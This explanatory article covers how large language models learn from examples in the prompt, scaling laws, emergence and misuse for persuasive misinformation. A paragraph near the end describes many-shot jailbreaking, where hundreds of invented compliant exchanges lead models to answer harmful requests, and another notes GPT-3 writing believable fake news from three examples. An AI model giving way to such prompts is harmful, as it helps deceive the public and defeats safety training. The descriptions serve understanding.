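# Few-shot and zero-shot abilities of large language models, and their use in writing persuasive misinformation

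## Language models, scale and tasks set by a prompt

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues, which also lets it write text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers first train a model only to predict text, using an enormous amount of writing from the web and books. The resulting model can translate, summarise, answer questions and do many other tasks that nobody specifically trained it to do. A user sets the task in the prompt, which is the text that the model continues or answers. Researchers call it zero-shot use when the prompt contains only an instruction, and few-shot use when it includes a few worked examples. Larger models generally do better at both. Users can also prompt a model to write false text that people believe, and researchers have argued for years about how much harm this causes.

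### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Lapata's University of Edinburgh lecture, *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, uses the example "ICML 2021 is hosted" (ICML is a machine-learning conference), for which the model assigns a probability of 0.20 to "online", 0.12 to "virtually", 0.08 to "by", and so on. To write, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again. It repeats this step well over a thousand times to write a thousand-word essay.

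The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. At each position in a real text, the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is always the next token in the text. GPT-3, the OpenAI model at the centre of the early research on prompts, had 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports training it on 300 billion tokens, about four-fifths of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

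Researchers measure how badly a model predicts by its loss. The usual version, cross-entropy loss, is the average over a text of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. If the next word in Lapata's example was "online", its probability of 0.20 adds $-\ln 0.20 \approx 1.61$ to the sum. A probability of 0.80 would have added only 0.22. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$ and carries the same information. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens.

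The text a language model learns to predict is varied enough that grammar alone does not get the loss very low. Predicting the word after "the capital of Peru is" requires knowing a fact, and predicting the end of a worked sum requires some arithmetic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) goes as far as to describe the other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing what learning to predict text produces.

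### Scale and the scaling laws

"Scale" refers to the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the training compute $C$, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so $C \approx 6ND$. For GPT-3, this is roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

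Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as any of the three quantities grew, provided the other two were not holding the model back. For parameters the curve is

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076$$

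where $N_c$ is a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. This is a power law: multiplying $N$ by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. For compute, well spent, the exponent is only about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by some 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The returns are very regular and very expensive.

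The curve cannot go on to zero, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor in it:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives $E$ as about 1.69 and the exponents as about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, with $A$ and $B$ both a little above 400. With GPT-3's figures, the parameter penalty is about 0.06 and the data penalty about 0.25, so GPT-3 was limited far more by too little text than by too few parameters.

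Hoffmann and colleagues tested the point by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks, as well as Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and the same compute budget. They recommended increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, which works out at around 20 tokens per parameter. Developers have since gone well past that ratio because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to scale, especially when comparing models from different years.

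Both formulas are curves fitted to experimental results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem, since different experiments yield different slopes. The law also describes loss averaged over a large amount of text. Brown and colleagues found that lower loss went with better results across many kinds of task, but neither formula predicts the score on a particular task, such as adding three-digit numbers or writing a believable article.

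### From fine-tuning to the prompt

In 2019, the standard way to get a language model to translate English into French was fine-tuning. A company would take a model already trained to predict text and train it further on translated pairs, typically thousands and sometimes hundreds of thousands. For each pair, such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", the training process would compare the model's output with the correct French and adjust the parameters. A different task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, needed another dataset and another round of training.

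Fine-tuning gave strong results on tests, but Brown and colleagues objected that it required gathering a dataset for every task. They also doubted some of the results, because a model trained on a narrow set of examples can pick up accidental regularities in them, and its test score then overstates how well it does the task.

Their alternative leaves the parameters alone and puts the task into the prompt. They distinguish three settings by the number of demonstrations, meaning worked examples, that the prompt contains:

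- **Few-shot:** the prompt contains a few demonstrations of the task, and nobody updates the parameters. With GPT-3 the number was usually between 10 and 100, because that was as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once.
- **One-shot:** the prompt contains exactly one demonstration, in addition to a description of the task in ordinary language.
- **Zero-shot:** the prompt contains no demonstration, only an instruction in ordinary language.

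Their own illustration is the translation of the word "cheese". The zero-shot prompt is

```
Translate English to French:
cheese =>
```

The one-shot prompt adds a single pair:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

A few-shot prompt has several pairs (two of the three below replace the paper's own):

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
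bread => pain
umbrella => parapluie
cheese =>
```

In all three forms the model continues the text, and a good continuation is "fromage". Next-token prediction can also classify text. Lapata gives a prompt with two short film reviews, each followed by the label "negative" or "positive", then a third review, "Amazing", with no label. The model assigns a probability of 0.88 to "positive" and 0.10 to "negative" as the next token, and the more probable label is its answer.

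Demonstrations show how to solve a problem and specify what the answer should look like. Brown and colleagues point out that a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash might not know which columns to include, and they call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in such cases. They note that one-shot prompts, which contain a description and one example, come closest to the way people often brief each other.

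Brown and colleagues warn that older papers sometimes used "zero-shot transfer" for the whole method because it did not update the model's parameters, even when the prompt contained demonstrations. They instead called the general method "meta-learning", in which a model develops broad skills during training and later uses them to adapt to a new task. They used "in-context learning" for only the second step, when the model adapts while processing a prompt, and "zero-shot" for prompts with no demonstrations. The "zero" refers only to examples in the prompt. A model can translate "cheese" into French from a zero-shot prompt only if its training text included French, and GPT-3's included plenty.

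### Post-training and the chatbot

The version of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues tested was a base model, meaning it had been trained only to predict text. Base models continue the text they are given, and the continuation may not be what the user wanted. When the researchers gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. One purpose of putting demonstrations in the prompt was to prevent such mistakes.

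Developers have since dealt with the problem by adding further stages of training, called post-training. In instruction tuning, they fine-tune the model on a large, varied collection of instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning usually comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to imitate people's judgements of which answers are better, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that an automatic checker can supply the score for mathematics and programming, for example by testing whether code compiles.

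Developers have returned to fine-tuning, but they now use it to teach models to follow instructions in general and no longer have to repeat it for every task. This made zero-shot use common. Anyone who types "put this letter into French" into a chatbot is making a zero-shot request. Post-training also teaches models to refuse some malicious requests, so a model may refuse to write something it is able to write.

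Post-training also complicates the idea of scale. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss from prediction training does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. That later stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Two chatbots built on equally good predictors may therefore differ a good deal in use. Van Duijn and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from prediction training, with the later stages only giving it a usable interface.

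### Misinformation and disinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to deceive, so the same sentence can be either, depending on why a person spreads it. A campaign worker who posts a false closing time for polling stations, hoping that the other side's voters will turn up late, is spreading disinformation. A voter who believes the post and forwards it to friends is spreading misinformation.

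Propaganda is communication meant to win an audience over to a cause. Unlike misinformation, it need not be false. For example, a government that floods social media with accurate reports of its rival's crimes is producing propaganda. An experiment may therefore show that machine-written propaganda changes minds without showing whether false claims do.

Language models also produce falsehoods by mistake. A chatbot might mix up two elections, for example, and tell a voter the wrong closing time for the polls. That answer may spread as misinformation, but nobody intended to deceive, and the remedy is a more accurate model. Greater accuracy does little to stop a user who deliberately asks for a falsehood, and a more capable model may carry out that request better.

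The paper in which Brown and colleagues announced GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 introduced few-shot learning at this scale and also tested whether readers could tell the model's news articles from human ones. Readers found this difficult. The researchers generated the articles with few-shot prompts, each containing three earlier news stories followed by a new title and subtitle. Their discussion of misuse lists misinformation first, ahead of spam and phishing. They reason that many such activities are limited by the need for people who can write well enough, and that a capable model could lower that barrier. Fine-tuning a model to write fake news would normally have required thousands of examples, whereas GPT-3 needed only three.

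## How models learn from examples in the prompt, and why larger ones do it better

### Eight sizes of the same model

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained, and the smallest had 125 million parameters. All eight trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of size. Averaged over 42 benchmarks (standard test sets with right and wrong answers), zero-shot scores rose steadily with size and few-shot scores rose faster. The researchers warn that this average mixes very different tasks and is not a rigorous measure, but the pattern also appears in individual tests. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, adding 64 examples to the prompt raised the smallest model's score from 1.8% to 5.5% and GPT-3's from 14.4% to 41.5%.

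How much examples helped GPT-3 itself depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.2% |
| Answering trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Choosing how a story or a set of instructions continues (HellaSwag) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |

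In the symbol-removal task, the model is given a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" and must produce "succession". Brown and colleagues made up this task because such strings are unlikely to occur in training text. With 100 examples in the prompt, the smallest model almost never succeeded, the 6.7-billion-parameter model got 11% right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 27%, and GPT-3 got 67%. GPT-3 could rarely do the task from the instruction alone, which the researchers took as a sign that it was learning the task from the prompt.

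Accuracy rises even more steeply with model size on three-digit addition. With examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model solved fewer than one problem in ten, while GPT-3 solved four in five. Memorised sums cannot account for much of this. The researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 addition problems in the test and found only 17. They also noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

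GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks no matter how many examples it was given. One was Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers tried several other phrasings of the task without success. They saw similar weakness on other tasks that require comparing two pieces of text, and suspected that part of the reason was that GPT-3 processes text only from left to right.

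Examples can also lower a model's accuracy. In the LAMBADA test, the model supplies the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues recast it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise so that the examples would show that exactly one word was missing. With the examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, while the smallest model's fell from 42.7% to 22.0%. The smallest model apparently could not pick up the pattern and was hindered by the unfamiliar format.

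### Recognising a task or learning one

GPT-3 could have used its examples in two ways, and these scores don't distinguish between them. Suppose a prompt contains ten film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". A model might work out from these examples how reviews and labels go together. Or it might have seen thousands of labelled reviews in training, and need the prompt only to recognise the task. Researchers call the first ability task learning and the second task recognition. Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 did some of each, depending on the task. Translation obviously comes from training, but the model seemed to learn to unscramble words from the examples in the prompt.

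Putting wrong answers in the prompt is a simple way to test whether a model works out the task from the examples or only recognises it. Wrong answers should ruin its performance in the first case but matter little in the second. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. They used each model in two ways, picking either the label most probable given the text or the label that made the text most probable, which gave 12 set-ups. They used 26 datasets covering classification and multiple choice, though they ran the two largest models on only six of them. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples, and they replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random.

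In nearly all the set-ups, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. With only two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type they examined, the model kept 92% to 100% of the improvement from correct examples. In the fourth, performance fell by almost 10%, but the model still did better than with no examples.

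Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. When the researchers swapped the example texts for unrelated sentences, scores in most set-ups fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, the models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. The examples evidently helped by showing what sort of text to expect, which answers were available and how to lay them out. Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. They were willing to call it learning in a looser sense, since the models adapted to the prompt and improved.

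Some tasks were exceptions to their averages. In the worst case, a model sorting financial news by sentiment lost nearly 14 points when the labels were random, and Min and colleagues acknowledge later work by Kim and colleagues in which reversed labels substantially hurt performance. They also tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, which excludes writing an article. Still, recognition is a plausible explanation for how the three news stories that Brown and colleagues put before each headline worked. GPT-3's training text contained a great deal of news, so the stories only needed to establish that the headline belonged to an article and not to a tweet.

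Reversed labels are a harsher test than random ones, because a model must contradict the ordinary meaning of the words to follow the prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models prompts in which positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa, with 16 examples of each class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the reversal would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed it would fall below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label reversed. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than guessing, which means the reversed examples weakened their existing associations without replacing them.

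Wei and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to override prior knowledge as they get larger. However, OpenAI had not disclosed the size of text-davinci-002, which was also trained differently from GPT-3. Google's PaLM models provide clearer evidence because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were all trained on the same data. The researchers replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn what each label stood for only from the examples. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models performed at chance and the largest performed well above it. On several easier tests even small models did better than chance, so the size at which this kind of learning appears depends on what the model has to learn.

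Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured both recognition and learning. They tested three families of models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets, using three versions of each prompt. The first had the correct labels, so models could use both abilities. The second had random labels, so only recognition could help. The third had no description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, which the researchers reassigned for each prompt, so only learning could help.

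With random labels, accuracy barely changed as the models grew or the prompts got longer, and even the smallest GPT-3 model in the study scored about ten points above chance with just eight examples. When the labels were arbitrary numbers, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large ones improved with each added example. Given 16 examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and Meta's openly released 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with the arbitrary numbers as with the real labels. Accuracy rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

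The findings of Pan and colleagues can also explain why random labels did so little harm a year earlier. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer and prompts of 16 examples, and under those conditions the gap between correct and random labels is small. It widens with larger models and longer prompts. This also explains much of GPT-3's results. Further examples add little once a small model has recognised the task, whereas a large model can also use the answers in them. On factual questions such as those in WebQuestions, larger models also have more stored facts to recall once the prompt has made the format clear.

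Van Duijn and colleagues write in their textbook that in-context learning first appeared at around 100 billion parameters and that the threshold has been falling as methods improve. A single threshold is hard to reconcile with Pan's results, because recognition was already present at 350 million parameters and the ability to learn new labels grew gradually. A falling threshold makes sense for the harder kinds of learning, since today's small models train on far more text than GPT-3 did.

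Greater sensitivity to the prompt also has a drawback. According to *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, a theoretical study from 2024, larger models are more easily distracted by noise because they cover more features of a text, while smaller ones concentrate on the most important features. Mistakes in a user's examples may therefore do more harm with a bigger model. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, also found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that the stronger the competition, the worse the model does with examples. They combined two small models to draw on both abilities, and the pair outperformed a model with more than twice as many parameters.

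Post-training shifts the balance again. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version that Google had tuned to follow instructions. Flan-PaLM was better at learning what "foo" and "bar" stood for, by almost 10 points at the smallest size. But when the labels were reversed, its accuracy never fell below chance, whereas PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Instruction tuning had strengthened both the ability to learn labels from examples and the reliance on the usual meanings of words, but it had strengthened that reliance more.

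### Copying what came next last time

These experiments look only at the prompts a model receives and the answers it gives. Other researchers have studied what happens inside the model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning among the proposed explanations. Some of these explanations are compatible, because some describe what the model computes and others describe which parts of it do the computing.

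The best-understood part of how models learn from examples in the prompt is the induction head, a kind of attention head. Large language models are almost all transformers, which are networks built from stacked layers. The network keeps a long list of numbers for every token in the text, and each layer updates those lists. Attention heads do much of this updating. At a given token, a head assigns a weight to each earlier token and brings in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

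Take the text "Petra Lindqvist opened the meeting, and then Petra". A surname the model has never encountered can still be the right prediction, and two heads working together can produce it:

1. When the network processes "Lindqvist", a head in an early layer brings in information about the token before it. The numbers for "Lindqvist" now record that it came after "Petra".
2. When "Petra" appears again, a head in a later layer searches for an earlier token with exactly that record, and gives "Lindqvist" a large weight.
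3. The same head copies "Lindqvist" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The later of the two attention heads is called the induction head. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes the pair as matching a prefix and copying what followed it. A long surname may be several tokens, in which case the steps repeat. No parameters change, and the model can continue a sequence that appears only in the prompt.

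Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, connected induction heads with in-context learning in general, which they defined broadly as predictions getting better as the text goes on. Their score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a large negative number means that the model predicts much better with the extra 450 tokens. Induction heads form abruptly during training, and the researchers argued that they account for much of this improvement. Training on ordinary writing favors these heads because names and unusual words tend to recur close together. For example, a surname that has occurred once in an article will probably occur again. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the heads take longer to form when the model trains on longer stretches of text.

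Researchers can test what a head does by switching it off. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict invented sequences of tokens whose pattern they could find only in the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

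Copying alone cannot explain how a model completes the prompt "sea otter => loutre de mer, cheese =>", because "cheese" does not appear earlier with a French word after it. To help here, induction heads would have to match something more abstract than the token itself, such as the relation between an English word and its translation. The existence of these heads does not by itself explain why large models are better at using examples either, since researchers have found them in small models too.

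### Examples as evidence

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They assume that every document in the training text has a hidden "concept" that governs what comes next. A phrase book continues differently from a collection of film reviews. To predict well, a model has to infer from the text so far which concept it is dealing with. A prompt is one more document, and the examples in it are evidence:

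$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, c)\; P(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

The model weighs the prediction that each concept $c$ would make by the probability of that concept, given the prompt.

A little arithmetic shows how quickly this can work. Suppose that the probability of the intended task is 1% before any examples, and that each example is ten times as likely to occur if this is the task as it would be otherwise. The odds start at 1 to 99 and every example multiplies them by ten:

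| Examples | Odds | Probability of the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | about 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | about 91% |

A fourth example raises the probability to 99%, and further examples add hardly anything. An instruction is also evidence, and one that favours the task by a thousand to one has the same effect as the three examples. This is why a clear zero-shot request can be enough.

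The Bayesian account fits the random-label results well. A list of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", strongly suggests sentiment classification even if half of the labels are wrong, because the reviews, the two label words and the layout are still evidence of the task. The account also fits the finding by Min and colleagues that scores hardly improved beyond eight examples.

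Reversed labels are harder for this account to explain. If a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against the labels being reversed and assumes that one label in ten is a mistake, an example with a reversed label has a probability of 0.9 if the whole prompt is reversed and 0.1 if it is not. Each such example therefore shifts the odds by a factor of nine. Five of them shift the odds by $9^5 = 59{,}049$, which should be enough for the model to favor reversal. Wei and colleagues used 32, and the GPT-3 models still did not infer that the labels were reversed. Either those models approximated Bayesian inference poorly at best, or a reversed task was not among the concepts they could infer. On this account, larger models do better because they predict text better, and a perfect predictor would make the correct inference.

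The account also makes it hard to separate recognition from learning. If "foo means negative" is itself one of the concepts available to the model, then learning an arbitrary label amounts to recognising an unusual task. Pan and colleagues concede that their experiments show that models can acquire a new set of labels from the prompt, but not whether they do so by learning something new or by a more advanced form of recognition.

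### Gradient descent inside the network

Other researchers, including von Oswald and colleagues (2022) and Akyürek and colleagues (2023), argued that a transformer can run a learning algorithm on the examples while it reads them. They proposed that the network imitates gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train models. It would do this with the temporary numbers it computes as it reads the prompt, without changing its parameters.

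The simplest case is fitting a straight line. The prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new $x$, and the task is to predict $y$ as $w \cdot x$ for some unknown $w$. If $w$ starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of $\eta$, gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the new $x$ is then

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

An attention head can compute exactly this sum. It has to give each earlier example a weight equal to $x_i \cdot x$, which measures how similar that example is to the new case, and bring in $y_i$ from it. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new $x$ of 3 and a step size of 0.2. The weights are 3 and 6, the weighted sum is $3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4 = 30$, and the prediction is $0.2 \times 30 = 6$, which is right for a line that doubles its input. One layer performs one step, and a deeper stack can perform several.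 (The derivation uses a simplified attention head, without the normalisation that standard ones apply to their weights.)

This proves that a transformer can actually learn from a prompt. Whether chatbots do it this way is much less certain, because the best evidence comes from small transformers trained only on problems like this one, not on ordinary language. Dai and colleagues did find similarities between in-context learning and fine-tuning on real datasets, but different procedures can produce similar results. Wei and colleagues found that sufficiently large language models could label lists of numbers "foo" or "bar" according to a linear rule. The models probably could not have recognised this task from their training text, but Wei and colleagues did not examine how they did it.

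### A task as a vector

Todd and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model can compress the examples in its prompt into a single list of numbers that represents the task, which they called a function vector. To find the one for antonyms, they gave a model many prompts containing pairs such as "hot" and "cold" and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, put the recorded averages back one head at a time, and noted which heads did most to restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages from those few heads. When the researchers added it to the model's internal numbers while it processed a prompt with no examples, the model often produced an antonym.

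In 2025 Yin and Steinhardt tested whether few-shot prompting relies more on induction heads or function-vector heads by switching off one kind or the other in 12 language models. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, so the researchers suggested that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism.

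The apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises partly because the groups measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better models predict text late in a long passage. That improvement comes largely from repeated names and phrases, which induction heads are well suited to predicting. A few-shot prompt requires a new answer to a new question. The invented sequences on which models collapsed without induction heads are more like the repeated names. The function-vector results are probably the better guide to a prompt with three news stories and a new headline, although nobody in this line of work tested anything as long as an article.

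In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced how models learn from examples in the prompt, layer by layer. Their main task was a reverse dictionary, in which the prompt gives a few descriptions with the words they define and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite" (answer: "moon"). Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, got 74.6% right with one example and 88.0% with 24, and hardly improved with more. The model's internal numbers changed rapidly through roughly the first 36 to 40 layers, then settled into a "conceptual subspace" in which the relations between concepts stayed the same from one layer to the next.

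As the researchers added examples, the arrangement also became more similar across different sets of examples, and it was most consistent in larger models. To test whether the arrangement mattered, they corrupted the prompt and then restored only the part of the model's internal state that lay in this subspace. They also removed that part from models with intact prompts and compared the result with removing a random part of the same size. They concluded that the model relies on the subspace to reach its answer, and that attention heads in the early and middle layers build it from the prompt. This goes somewhat beyond a vector for "antonym" or "translate", since the examples appear to organise a whole set of concepts for the task. The study covered only short answers to well-defined questions.

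### Hundreds of examples, and none

Some models can now take in a million tokens or more, enough for hundreds or thousands of examples, while GPT-3 had room for 100 at most. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that prompts with this many examples did much better than few-shot prompts on a wide range of tasks. With enough examples, the model could largely override its existing associations and follow reversed labels, and on some tasks it performed about as well as a fine-tuned model.

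The levelling-off in the earlier studies is consistent with this. If the model only has to recognise the task, a handful of examples is enough, as in the Bayesian table. Further examples help when they contain something the model does not already know. Min and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that larger sets of examples would help mainly with the link between inputs and answers.

In-context learning can also weaken a model's safety training. Olsson and colleagues had warned that it makes a model's behavior after a long prompt harder to anticipate. In 2024 Anil and colleagues at Anthropic filled prompts with up to several hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a real request. Models that refused after a few such exchanges often complied after hundreds, and the effect grew with the number of exchanges according to a power law. A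 long prompt can therefore partly undo a chatbot's safety training, even if the user has no access to the model's parameters.

Examples have become less useful for everyday requests. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, can even do worse with them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, its researchers reported that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's scores. They advised users to describe the problem directly, specify the format of the answer and leave out the examples. They did not establish the cause. R1's reinforcement learning may have already given it an effective way of working through problems, and short worked examples may have drawn it towards a worse one. The benchmark problems were also clear without examples. Examples may still be easier to provide than a description when a firm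 wants letters in its house style or complaints sorted by its own coding scheme.

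## What makes an ability emergent, and whether the jumps come from the metric

GPT-3's success at three-digit addition, which its second-largest version mostly got wrong, is a standard example of what researchers call an "emergent" ability, a term they took from physics and biology. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition that most later work uses: larger models have the ability and smaller ones lack it. (Jason Wei, the lead author, also worked on the reversed-label experiments of 2023.)

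They attached two claims to this definition. The first is that the score stays close to guessing until the models reach a certain scale, then rises well above it. The second is that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the curve of the smaller models. The first can be true without the second, since a score might shoot up at exactly the scale somebody had calculated. Forecasting is a separate problem, and the best-known critique of emergence first addressed the shape of the curve.

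### Where the thresholds lay

Wei and colleagues ran few experiments of their own. They collected published results for several families of models, plotted each score against training compute, and looked for curves that ran flat and then turned upwards. Some of the cases they listed:

| Ability | Models | Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
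| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Solving maths word problems with chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Answering exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla | 3–5 × 10²³ | 70–280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. Models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than guessing on average. Wei and colleagues counted a technique as emergent if it helped large models but had no effect on small ones or made them perform worse. In chain-of-thought prompting, the worked examples in the prompt include intermediate steps, which leads the model to write out its own steps before answering. This technique began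 to beat ordinary prompting at about 10²³ FLOPs.

GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, which Brown and colleagues partly blamed on its left-to-right processing. PaLM also reads from left to right, but its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, scored above chance. More scale was enough for this task, without the redesign that Brown and colleagues had suggested.

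Such cases were common. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Two of the co-authors went through 210 of them by hand, because "near-random" is a matter of judgement, and classed 67 as emergent. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* added 51 MMLU subjects and some individual tasks and prompting techniques.

The length of that list is a little misleading. For 44 of the 51 MMLU subjects, the evidence is that Chinchilla scored at chance level with 7 billion parameters and better with 70 billion, with no model in between. GPT-3 likewise had no version between 13 and 175 billion. When each model is at least ten times the size of the one before, we can't tell a steep climb from a sudden jump.

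Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability emerges can change. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. PaLM also used less training compute than either, and the researchers suggested better training data as one reason for its results. Instruction tuning at first seemed to help only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but another group later made it work at 11 billion with a different architecture. The figures in the table therefore describe particular model families trained with the methods of 2020 to 2022.

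### The case for a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Their argument goes in steps:

1. As models in a family grow, the probability that they produce each correct token rises smoothly. The scaling laws make this plausible, because average loss per token falls smoothly with size.
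2. Researchers often use a metric that gives credit only for a completely correct answer. A sum with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as gibberish.
3. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent of one another, it gets all $n$ tokens right with probability $p^n$.
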